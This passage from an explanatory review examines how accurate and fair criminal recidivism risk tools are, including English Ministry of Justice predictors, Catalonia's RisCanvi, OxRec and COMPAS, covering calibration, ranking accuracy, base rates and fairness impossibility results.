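| Accuracy (share of predictions that were right) | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of predicting "no" for everyone | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.0% | 4.5% |

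Both models were less accurate than a rule of never flagging anyone, which is nearly always right when the outcome is rare but finds no dangerous people. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who went on to a conviction for serious violence, is more informative. For men it was 18%, four times the base rate. For women it was 4.5%, or about one in 22, in a small test group, and 8.9%, or one in 11, on the data used to build the model. The researchers report one in 15 in their text, which matches neither figure.

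The models also missed most of the people who were later convicted of serious violence. The results on the model-building data imply that, of every 1,000 men, the model flagged about 37, of whom seven later had such a conviction. It missed another 38 who did. Setchi and colleagues give two reasons why no model of this sort could be very precise. Serious violence depends on situations that a person may never encounter, and probation staff already supervise the riskiest people more closely, which may prevent some offences.

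For men, the most precise warning signs were violent incidents in prison. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The Ministry's current tool leaves out prison behaviour. It also relies on counts of past offences that a probation officer can work out by mental arithmetic from a police printout. Measures that included how recent and how serious the offences were predicted better. Housing problems, a standard dynamic factor, were not among the top 40 warning signs for men or women. The researchers suspect that the assessments were out of date, since staff often update them only after a major event such as a new court case.

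Police data had prompted the project, but adding them to the existing model brought no significant improvement, probably because they repeated what the criminal record already showed. Greater Manchester Police and West Midlands Police supplied 244 variables, including dropped charges and incidents that never led to a charge, but only for about 8% of the people in the study. A model for men built on police data alone did about as well as the full model, though with much wider margins of error. The results give the Ministry no reason to collect police data for this purpose, although the sample was too small to prove that such data are worthless.

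Before the study came out, the *Guardian* reported on the project under the headline "UK creating prediction tool to identify people most likely to kill". The Ministry replied that the project was research and that no working tool existed. The headline exaggerates, because killings were only part of the outcome being predicted and everyone in the data already had a conviction. But the research had a practical aim, since Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison incidents to future predictors of violence and considering explainable boosting for the next generation of tools.

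### What complexity buys

In the English study, more complex models performed only slightly better. Explainable boosting beat logistic regression by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A significance test suggests the gain is real, but the test compared five overlapping portions of the same data, which tends to overstate certainty. Removing the prison records lowered the score from 0.139 to 0.133, three times the gain from the better algorithm. All three new models beat the Ministry's current tool, which is itself a logistic regression. This again suggests that the extra variables mattered more than the type of model.

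Singh and Castillo (2026) reach a similar result with even simpler models in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They set out to improve RisCanvi, the logistic regression that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi combines 20 static and 23 dynamic factors to predict whether someone will return to prison for a new crime committed within five years of release.

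Singh and Castillo first had to identify who had reoffended. A return to prison was not enough evidence, because some prisoners return for offences that predate their release. Officials had applied the legal rules by hand, which was slow and left RisCanvi with little recent data. Singh and Castillo turned the rules into a program. For each person released, it ignores the case that led to the original sentence, looks for convictions for crimes dated after the release, and checks whether the earliest falls within five years. For a case recorded as detention before trial, it uses the date of detention. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked random samples and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels matched the official ones. It then reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. The finished dataset covers 17,542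 releases from 2010 to 2019, 17 times as many as were used to build RisCanvi, and has a reoffending rate of 39%.

Singh and Castillo then looked for a good scale with whole-number weights, using a method by the computer scientists Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin. Rounding a regression's weights can reduce its accuracy unpredictably. Ustun and Rudin's method instead searches directly among whole-number scales for the one with the fewest errors. Singh and Castillo allowed weights from 0 to 9, plus 25, 50 and 100, with no negative weights, and coded every factor so that a higher value meant more risk. Gaining a qualification or stopping drug use can therefore never raise a prisoner's score.

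The competing model was CatBoost, a complex boosting method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. The table gives results for 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders the model flagged and the share of non-reoffenders it did not flag, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
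|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi (logistic regression) | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Whole-number scales (average of ten) | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% |

The whole-number scales came within a percentage point of CatBoost. Both look far better than RisCanvi, but some of that lead may come from the choice of cut-off. RisCanvi flags very few people, so it misses 84% of reoffenders and wrongly flags only 5% of people who don't reoffend. A lower cut-off would catch more reoffenders with the same formula. Singh and Castillo do not report ranking accuracy, which would separate the quality of the formula from the choice of cut-off.

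The two studies used similar data, mostly lists of facts about people's records and circumstances. Complex models might gain more from information that does not fit into such lists. Setchi and colleagues suggest using language software to extract facts from probation officers' notes, but they had no time to try it. With the usual items, a complex model adds very little accuracy, and an agency that chooses one gives up a formula that a prisoner's lawyer could check by hand.

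### When equally accurate models disagree

One problem with simple models is that many may be equally good. If two scales are right equally often but only one flags Daniel, his label depends on which one the agency happened to choose.

To see how far this can go, take ten models that are each wrong about 30 people in every 100. If they are all wrong about the same 30, they agree about everyone. If the errors spread as evenly as possible, each person has three models wrong about him and seven right. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 3 × 7 = 21 of those pairs disagree, so two models picked at random agree only 53% of the time. Singh and Castillo prove that an even spread is always the worst case. For *K* models with an average error rate of *L*, the average agreement between pairs is at least

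1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

where μ is *K* times *L* and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. With ten models and an error rate of 0.3, μ is 3, δ is 0 and the formula gives the same 53%.

They then measured how often models agreed in practice. Starting from their ten best scales, they searched for others whose error rates were within one percentage point of the best and differed least between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models with quite different weights. For a randomly chosen person released in 2019, two randomly chosen models gave the same answer 91% of the time. If each model was wrong about 35% of the time, as the first ten scales were on average, the lowest possible agreement would have been about 54%.

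All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the remaining roughly 30%, two randomly chosen models disagreed about three times in ten, which is a high rate if the label affects parole. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off. Earlier studies, including some on the American tool COMPAS, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements, such as the ban on negative weights, left less room for models to differ. Their result comes from one prison system and one family of models, so it does not show that disagreement is usually this limited.

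For the doubtful cases, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns him, so he is labelled high-risk only if all of them agree. They draw on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, and note that a prisoner can hardly argue for using a model that scores him lower if he doesn't know it exists. On the 2019 releases, this policy had a false positive rate of 27.8% and a false negative rate of 31.1%. Compared with the average whole-number scale, it would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more reoffenders. Its balanced accuracy was 70.6%, slightly higher than for a single scale.

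The policy also narrowed the largest gap in false positive rates between groups to half a percentage point, compared with 7.5 points for RisCanvi. That figure warrants some caution, because the gap was 14 points on the data used to build the models.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with disagreement between models. The training data included people released from 2015 to 2018 only if they had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. Singh and Castillo think this is one reason a policy that lowers everyone's score did well. They compared the policy with averaging the models, picking one at random and taking the highest score, but not with raising the cut-off on a single scale. A higher cut-off would also have flagged fewer people, and an agency could use one without maintaining 78 models.

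## How accurate the scores are

A parole board that sees "30%" beside Daniel's name could be misled in two ways. The actual reoffending rate among people with that score might be 45%, or people who go on to reoffend might score no higher than people who don't.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30% of people scored at 30% reoffend. *Ranking accuracy* is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually call this measure the AUC ("area under the curve").

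The tool in the earlier example flagged 200 of the 300 reoffenders and 200 of the 700 other people. If every reoffender is paired with every non-reoffender, the tool flagged only the reoffender in about 48% of pairs, only the non-reoffender in about 10%, and both or neither in the rest. Counting each of those ties as half a correct ranking gives a ranking accuracy of 0.69.

A tool can be well calibrated but rank people poorly, or the reverse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people reoffend. A tool that scores everyone at 30% is perfectly calibrated, but its ranking accuracy is 0.5, no better than chance. Another tool scores each future reoffender at 4% and everyone else at 2%. It ranks people perfectly, but its scores imply 26 reoffenders instead of 300. An agency offering 50 programme places to the 50 riskiest people needs only good ranking, but a court that reads the percentage as a person's risk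 also needs calibration.

### The 2024 revalidation in England and Wales

OGRS3, the reconviction formula that probation staff use in England and Wales, is based on cases from early 2002, and several related formulas are nearly as old. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 of the Ministry of Justice's formulas on 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison under supervision in the second half of 2018. The researchers followed each person for two years and counted offences that had led to a conviction or caution by November 2022. They chose 2018 to avoid the effects of the pandemic, but every follow-up period still included the first lockdown, in spring 2020.

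Some people went back to prison during those two years for something other than the offence under study. In the analysis of serious reoffending, about a fifth of the group did so, according to the Ministry of Justice's technical appendix, *Revalidation* (2024). The researchers allowed for this when they measured ranking. If a court jailed a man for burglary after six months, they compared him only with people who had reoffended by then. They did not adjust the observed reoffending rates in this way, so those rates probably understate how many people would have reoffended if the whole group had been free for the full two years.

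Craik and colleagues judged calibration by odds instead of percentage points. They called a tool well calibrated if the observed odds of reoffending differed from the predicted odds by less than 25%, or if chance could explain the gap. An error was "very large" if the observed odds were at least double the predicted odds, or at most half. The table shows five of the tools in use. Its predicted rates are calculated from the observed rates and the gaps the researchers report.

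| Tool | Outcome | Group | Predicted | Observed | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | Any proven reoffending | Everyone | 48.9% | 45.1% | 0.736 |
| RSR SNSV (static version) | Serious non-sexual violence | Everyone | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.761 |
| RSR | Any serious violent or sexual offence | Everyone | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.752 |
| OSP/C | Contact sexual offence | Men with a sexual conviction | 1.05% | 2.16% | 0.676 |
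| OSP/I | Offence involving indecent images of children | Men with a sexual conviction | 0.84% | 1.50% | 0.857 |

OGRS3's prediction was off by 3.8 percentage points, the largest error in the table, but the tool counts as well calibrated because 49% and 45% are close in relative terms. OSP/C's prediction was off by only 1.1 points, yet about twice as many men reoffended as it predicted.

A formula can also be accurate on average but wrong for particular score bands or groups. For people in its high band, OGRS3 predicted a reoffending rate about 6 percentage points too high. The serious-violence formula matched the overall rate almost exactly, but underestimated the rate for people aged 18 to 20 and for some ethnic groups.

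The OASys Violence Predictor, which predicts any non-sexual violence, requires a full OASys assessment, and only 44,684 of the people had one. For them it was well calibrated but had somewhat lower ranking accuracy than most of the other tools. Part of the reason may be that people with a full assessment are more alike than people in the caseload as a whole, which makes them harder to rank. OGRS3's ranking accuracy also fell, from 0.736 to 0.711, when the researchers restricted it to the same people.

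Dynamic factors improved accuracy only slightly, despite their prominence in sentence planning. Among people with a full assessment, adding them to the serious-violence formula raised its ranking accuracy from 0.737 to 0.751. For any reoffending, the best formula with dynamic factors reached 0.717, compared with 0.711 without them.

Scores also become less accurate as people spend time in the community without reoffending. Craik and colleagues repeated the exercise on everyone under probation supervision on 30 June 2018, many of whom had already gone months without reoffending. OGRS3 doesn't account for that time, and this time the rates it predicted for its medium, high and very high bands were 13 to 17 percentage points too high. Two newer formulas, which lower the score with each offence-free month, were at most about 7 points too high in any band. The Ministry developed them years ago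 but lacked the resources to introduce them. If Daniel has gone a year without reoffending and his probation officer still relies on the OGRS3 score from his release date, it will probably overstate his risk.

### Repairing the sexual-offence tools

HMPPS introduced OSP/C and OSP/I, two formulas based on static factors, in 2021. The revalidation covered 5,921 men convicted of a sexual offence. OSP/C's scores implied about 62 contact reoffenders, and there were about 128. OSP/I's scores implied about 50 image reoffenders, and there were about 89. OSP/I ranked men better than any other tool in the study but was poorly calibrated. In its high band, it predicted a rate nearly 10 percentage points too low.

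OSP/C had problems with both. Its ranking accuracy fell from 0.763 in earlier research to 0.676. *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* (Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to a change in what counted as a "contact" offence. The tool's developers used data from the early 2000s, when a contact offence involved physical contact. New laws then created offences such as inciting a child to sexual activity or sending a child sexual messages, which often happen online, and HMPPS told staff in its guidance to count many of these as contact offences too.

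Emeagi and colleagues tested how well OSP/C predicted each type of reoffending, using data on 22,231 men under supervision in June 2018. Its ranking accuracy was 0.784 for contact offences against adults, 0.666 for direct contact with children and 0.596 for indirect contact with children, which is not far above guessing. Because men tended to repeat the type of offence they had committed before, the researchers proposed moving indirect offences from OSP/C to the images tool, which would then count past indirect offences and predict new ones.

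This raised the contact tool's ranking accuracy from 0.664 to 0.743, but nearly all of the gain came from dropping the outcome that the tool predicted badly. The old and new versions predicted direct contact offences almost equally well. The images tool improved more clearly, with the new version predicting indirect offences better than the old one in all 1,000 random resamples of the data.

HMPPS's *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*, a policy note published with the research, adopted both changes and promised them within ten weeks. HMPPS kept using the old tools in the meantime, arguing that the gaps between predicted and actual rates did not compromise its practice of managing men within risk bands, and that the new tools would eliminate those gaps. The OSP/C bands did put men in the right order, with 0.8% of those in the low band committing a contact offence, compared with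 8.3% in the very high band. But the RSR adds the two sexual scores to the violence score, and its bands are set by percentage, with "low" ending just under 3%. A sexual score that is too low could therefore leave a man in too low an RSR band.

The *Circles of Support and Accountability report* says the tools were renamed the Sexual Reoffending Predictor on 23 February 2026. The CSA Centre's *What information does the Probation Service hold that may be useful?* describes its two parts, one for direct contact and one for images and indirect contact. The evidence for the redesign still comes from the men supervised in 2018, and the population has kept changing. The share of these men with a past indirect offence against a child rose from 13% in the 2018 caseload to 19% in the 2022 caseload. The redesigned tool's predicted percentages need a separate test against newer reoffending rates.

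### OxRec in England

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) is a regression formula for predicting violent reoffending. Researchers built it from the records of 37,100 people released from prison in Sweden. Its 14 items include age, previous violence, employment, drug use disorder and neighbourhood deprivation. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 1,770 people who left prison for the Thames Valley police area between April 2017 and March 2018. Within two years, 43% had a violent reoffence on record.

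In the English study, the actual risk was two to three times what OxRec's original formula predicted. But that study counted people whom the police merely suspected as well as those convicted, whereas the Swedish study counted only convictions. The mismatch therefore doesn't show how badly the Swedish formula would predict English convictions. The English records also lacked data on education, income and severe mental illness, so the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average for those items.

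The researchers then raised the formula's baseline and adjusted how strongly the items as a whole affected the result. The updated scores were well calibrated, although still slightly too high for low-risk people and too low for high-risk people. They fitted and tested the update on the same 1,770 people, so the average was bound to improve, and a new group would be a harder test.

Ranking accuracy was 0.71. The next table shows the *sensitivity* and *specificity* that Beaudry and colleagues report at four cut-offs for two-year risk. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-reoffenders it leaves unflagged.

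| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 4% | 44% |
| 30% | 93% | 27% | 49% |
| 40% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| 50% | 49% | 77% | 62% |

At the 40% cut-off, OxRec flags about 590 of the 765 people who reoffended violently and about 460 of the 1,005 who did not. Overall, 43% of the group reoffended violently, compared with 56% of those flagged. Beaudry and colleagues accept this many false positives if a flag leads to extra treatment or support. The false positives would be much harder to accept if a flag kept people in prison.

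A larger English validation is under way. Dickson, Short and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a risk assessment tool (OxRec) of violent reoffending*, use linked crime and education records for people released between 2008 and 2021. They define violence by official offence codes, in line with the Swedish study, and have the education data that the Thames Valley test lacked. They also plan to check whether adding information such as school exclusions improves the predictions. The abstract for their presentation gives no results.

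### Rare violence and the likelihood ratio

OxRec's 56% is as high as it is largely because 43% of the group had the outcome. In the United States, police typically arrest only 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how accurate a tool must be for a flag to mean much at such low rates.

Call the base rate π, the share of future offenders whom the tool flags *s*, and the share of everyone else whom it flags *q*. Correct flags make up sπ of the whole group and wrong flags make up q(1 − π), so the positive predictive value (PPV) is

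PPV = sπ / [sπ + q(1 − π)]

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flag is right:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (s / q) × [π / (1 − π)]

The *likelihood ratio* is s/q, or how many times more often the tool flags people who will have the outcome than people who will not. A flag multiplies the odds by this number. For a PPV of at least α, a tool therefore needs

s / q ≥ [α / (1 − α)] × [(1 − π) / π]

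Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants, and police would rearrest 30 of them (3%) for violence if they were released. The tool flags 15 of those 30 (50%) and 97 of the other 970 (10%), so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 13%. A flag multiplies the odds of rearrest for violence by 5, the likelihood ratio, but those odds start at only 30 to 970. If the court detained all 112 flagged defendants, it would detain about seven people for each violent offence prevented. Pollanen calls this the *number needed to detain*. The calculation assumes that detention prevents all 15 offences and causes none later.

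The same tool would need a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its flags to be correct. If it still flagged half of the future offenders, it could wrongly flag only 15 of the other 970 defendants.

| Base rate | Ratio needed for PPV of 25% | For 50% | For 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools at about 2 to 6. In records from Broward County, Florida, the high-risk label of COMPAS, a commercial American tool, had a ratio of 4.3 for violent reoffending. English results fall in or below that range. The flags in the men's model by Setchi and colleagues imply a ratio of about 4.7, and OxRec's flags at the 40% cut-off imply a ratio of about 1.7.

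Recalibration can't raise the ratio, because rescaling the scores leaves people in the same order. A stricter cut-off usually raises it, but the tool then misses more future offenders. Ranking accuracy does little to reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. Pollanen estimates that a tool with a ranking accuracy of 0.70 has a PPV of about 70% when half the group has the outcome, but only about 10% when 3% do.

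The algebra is correct, but the base rates are uncertain because outcomes are known only for released defendants, a problem called selective labels. If detained defendants were more dangerous than released ones, the true base rate is higher and a tool needs a lower likelihood ratio. Pollanen says this makes the analysis more conservative, but it does the opposite, because a base rate that is too low exaggerates the difficulty of prediction. The main conclusion holds even if the true base rate is much higher, since at 6% a flag would still need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time.

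The formula also doesn't determine how high a PPV should be. Pollanen uses 50% as a reference point because it matches the legal idea of "more likely than not", but does not claim that detention law requires it.

### Heavily policed groups

Pollanen also argues that heavy policing limits how precise a tool can be. A tool might count ten yes-or-no markers, such as a past arrest or a missed hearing, and flag anyone who has enough of them. If members of two groups are equally likely to commit violence but police stop people in one group more often, that group's members will collect more markers, even if they will never be violent.

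In Pollanen's example, each marker appears in 15% of people who will not offend in the lightly policed group and 35% of such people in the heavily policed group. The tool flags 62% of future offenders in both groups, but its false positive rate is 1.1% in the lightly policed group and 14.8% in the heavily policed group. If 3% of each group will offend, 64% of the people flagged in the lightly policed group are future offenders, compared with 11% in the heavily policed group.

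The example assumes that future offenders have the same number of markers in both groups. That is doubtful, because officers who stop more harmless people presumably stop more dangerous ones too. When Pollanen gives future offenders in the heavily policed group about a tenth more markers, the gap in PPV narrows from roughly sixfold to fivefold. Even if the tool flagged every future offender in that group and its false positive rate stayed at 14.8%, the PPV would be only 17%. A higher cut-off for heavily policed people might restore some of the lost PPV, but the tool would then treat two people with the same record differently.

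The size of the gap is much less believable than its direction. In the lightly policed group, the imaginary tool has a likelihood ratio of 57, roughly ten times that of the real tools Pollanen describes, so real tools have far less precision to lose. Real markers also overlap, since an arrest often leads to a conviction, and Pollanen's example allows for only moderate overlap.

The model also uses violence itself as the outcome. If flags were checked against arrests instead, those in the heavily policed group would look more accurate than they are, because heavy policing inflates arrests too.

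Pollanen's check on the Florida data can't settle whether policing or behaviour explains why Black defendants had more risk factors. They had 1.8 times as many on average as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. When one group has more risk factors, a fixed cut-off tends to produce a proportionally larger gap in false positive rates than in the average number of risk factors, whichever is the cause.

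### Whether a group rate says anything about one person

Even a perfectly calibrated 30% describes a group, and Daniel will either reoffend or not. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, argued that such figures are virtually meaningless for an individual. They took two widely used point scales, one for violent and one for sexual reoffending, and gave each risk category a 95% confidence interval, a range meant to show how uncertain the estimated rate is. They then repeated the calculation with a group size of one, to represent a single person.

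By their method, if 30 of 100 people with Daniel's score reoffended, the interval for the group runs from about 22% to 40%. With a group size of one, it runs from about 2% to 90%. On that basis, they advised using actuarial tools with great caution or not at all.

Statisticians objected that the second calculation has no sensible meaning. The formula uses the share of a sample that reoffended, and in a sample of one that share can only be 0% or 100%, never 30%. The resulting interval would be just as wide if a million past cases had established the rate as exactly 30%, so its width doesn't measure the tool's quality. Hanson and Howard (2010) made a related point in *Individual Confidence Intervals Do Not Inform Decision-Makers About the Accuracy of Risk Assessment Evaluations*. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reviewed the technical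 arguments and concluded that they should play no role in the debate.

The replies are right about the calculation. A 30% score, like the rain forecast in Hoffman and Beck's comparison, can be well or badly calibrated, and people can act on it sensibly.

The underlying worry is still partly justified. Confidence intervals for groups are legitimate, but they can be wide when the group is small. Burgess's riskiest category held 25 men, of whom 76% violated parole, and the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 89%. Daniel also belongs to many groups. Men with two convictions, burglars aged 24 and people with no settled address all have different reoffending rates, and the rate he is given depends on which items the developers chose.

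The legal scholar Sonja Starr has raised a different objection, asking whether statistics about a group can justify punishing one of its members, and better data would not answer that question. But if a judge detains people because of a flag that is right 13% of the time, then on average 87 of every 100 people detained would not have been rearrested for violence, even if each hearing feels individual.

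## Whether the scores treat groups equally

A tool can be accurate overall and still make different mistakes about different groups. The best-known dispute over this is about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe, now part of equivant, created in 1998.

COMPAS is a set of scales. The one for general reoffending draws on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and signs of juvenile delinquency. The one for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, record of non-compliance, and problems with work and education. Neither uses race. Each scale gives a score from 1 to 10, labeled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Northpointe treats the exact formulas as trade secrets, a practice that the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered in the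 Loomis case.

### The Broward County dispute

In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They opened with two arrests in Florida. A Black 18-year-old woman with a juvenile record for misdemeanours scored 8 after grabbing a child's bicycle and scooter. A white 41-year-old man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery scored 3 after shoplifting tools. Two years later, the woman had no new charges and the man was in prison for stealing from a warehouse.

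One pair of defendants proves little, because any tool will rank some pairs wrongly, and age may explain much of the difference between these two. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, with criminal record, race and sex held constant.

The statistical case is stronger. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases suggested that about 4% of the matches were wrong. A person counted as reoffending if booked into jail for a new crime within two years. Traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and arrests for crimes that predated the score did not count.

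The main comparison covers 7,214 people and treats a medium or high score as a flag. These are the results for the two largest groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants.

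*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts Northpointe's reply that the proper test was the last row. Police later rearrested about six in ten flagged defendants of either race, so a flag indicated roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups. Other researchers found that the individual scores were well calibrated by race. If anything, the scores slightly understated the risk of rearrest for Black defendants. ProPublica's own counts imply that 35% of Black defendants with a low score were rearrested, compared with 29% of white defendants.

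COMPAS did worse on sex than on race by Northpointe's test. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men rated high risk were rearrested within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters kept people with less than two years of follow-up if they had reoffended but dropped them if they had not. Applying the same two-year rule to everyone lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also lowers positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%, if the error rates stay the same. The error rates hardly change, because each one is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The mistake therefore makes COMPAS's flags look more reliable than they were, but it does not change ProPublica's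 main finding.

The disparity remains when the cutoff for a flag is raised above 5, which some critics also considered too low. When ProPublica flagged only people with scores of 8 or more, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged.

Differences in criminal record explain part of the gap. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, type of charge and number of previous offences reduced the ratio to 1.7. The remaining gap may come from items that COMPAS uses but the public data lack, such as drug involvement, so it doesn't show that the formula detects race.

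### Why both sides could be right

Suppose that 50% of the people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, and 30% in another group of the same size. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged, if 60% of flags are correct | 500 | 300 |
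| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Nobody designed the tool to do this. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool correctly flags more people there. Because a fixed share of flags is wrong, the tool also wrongly flags more people in group A, which has fewer people who would not reoffend.

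The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. Correct flags make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

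If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates of reoffending, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or flags no reoffenders. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% and 39% and the PPVs were nearly equal, so the error rates had to differ. ProPublica reported the unequal error rates and Northpointe reported the similar PPVs, and both described the same data correctly.

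An agency can choose which measure to equalise, but it has to leave another unequal. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 17% with the PPV still at 60%, the tool would have to miss 74% of group A's reoffenders instead of 40%. If both groups instead had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 40%, 78% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 60% in group B. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants, with the PPV held at 59%, would raise Black defendants' false negative rate from 28% to around 70%.

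In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about three conditions on the scores themselves, before anyone applies a cut-off: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups.

A short argument shows why these conflict. Call the average score of reoffenders *x* and the average score of non-reoffenders *y*. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate, so

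px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = (1 − x) × p / (1 − p)

Two groups with different base rates have different values of p/(1 − p), but *x* and *y* are supposed to be the same for both. That is possible only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the tool must give every reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%.

The theorem has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the shared base rate as a score, though such a tool is useless for distinguishing higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results apply to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates of risk.

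Neither result determines how large the gaps must be. Singh and Castillo's policy for Catalan prisoners nearly closed the gap in false positive rates.

### OASys by ethnicity, sex and age

Much of the evidence on racial bias comes from Broward County, Florida. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) reviewed 56 American studies in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, and 79% of those studies concluded that AI and machine learning can or do contribute to bias in risk assessment. Atkinson and Casagrande warned that this result relies heavily on the Broward County data.

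A much larger test comes from England and Wales. Moore (2015), in *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)*, reports how two early OASys predictors performed on 92,514 cases of people who began community sentences or left custody between 2004 and 2006. Both predictors are 100-point scales that combine static and dynamic factors. The outcome measured was proven reoffending within two years.

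| Group | Non-violent: ranking accuracy | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Violent: ranking accuracy | Predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.797 | 44.1% | 41.5% | 0.744 | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| Asian | 0.767 | 32.8% | 36.2% | 0.723 | 22.0% | 21.5% |
| Mixed ethnicity | 0.744 | 47.9% | 47.6% | 0.707 | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| Black | 0.741 | 40.6% | 42.8% | 0.713 | 26.7% | 27.0% |
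| Women | 0.822 | 39.5% | 35.8% | 0.763 | 19.8% | 19.5% |
| Men | 0.789 | 43.1% | 41.0% | 0.737 | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| Aged 18–19 | 0.741 | 51.5% | 51.6% | 0.702 | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| Aged 51 or over | 0.780 | 14.8% | 13.5% | 0.806 | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Both tools ranked white offenders more accurately than Black, Asian or mixed-ethnicity offenders, although chance could explain the gap for Asian offenders on violence. A tool can rank a group poorly whether the group's scores are too high, too low or right on average. For non-violent offending, the minority groups' scores were too low. Black and Asian offenders reoffended more often than predicted, and white offenders less often.

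Because people with similar risks are harder to rank, the researchers recalculated the figures as if each ethnic group had the same spread of scores as white offenders. For non-violent offending, the figure for Asian offenders rose to 0.794, almost the same as for white offenders. The figures for Black and mixed-ethnicity offenders rose only to 0.766 and 0.768, so the tool ranked those groups less well even after this adjustment. After a similar adjustment, the figures for women and men were almost equal for non-violent offending (0.793 and 0.789), but the figure for women was lower for violence (0.720 against 0.737). That adjustment also reversed the order of the youngest and oldest groups for violence.

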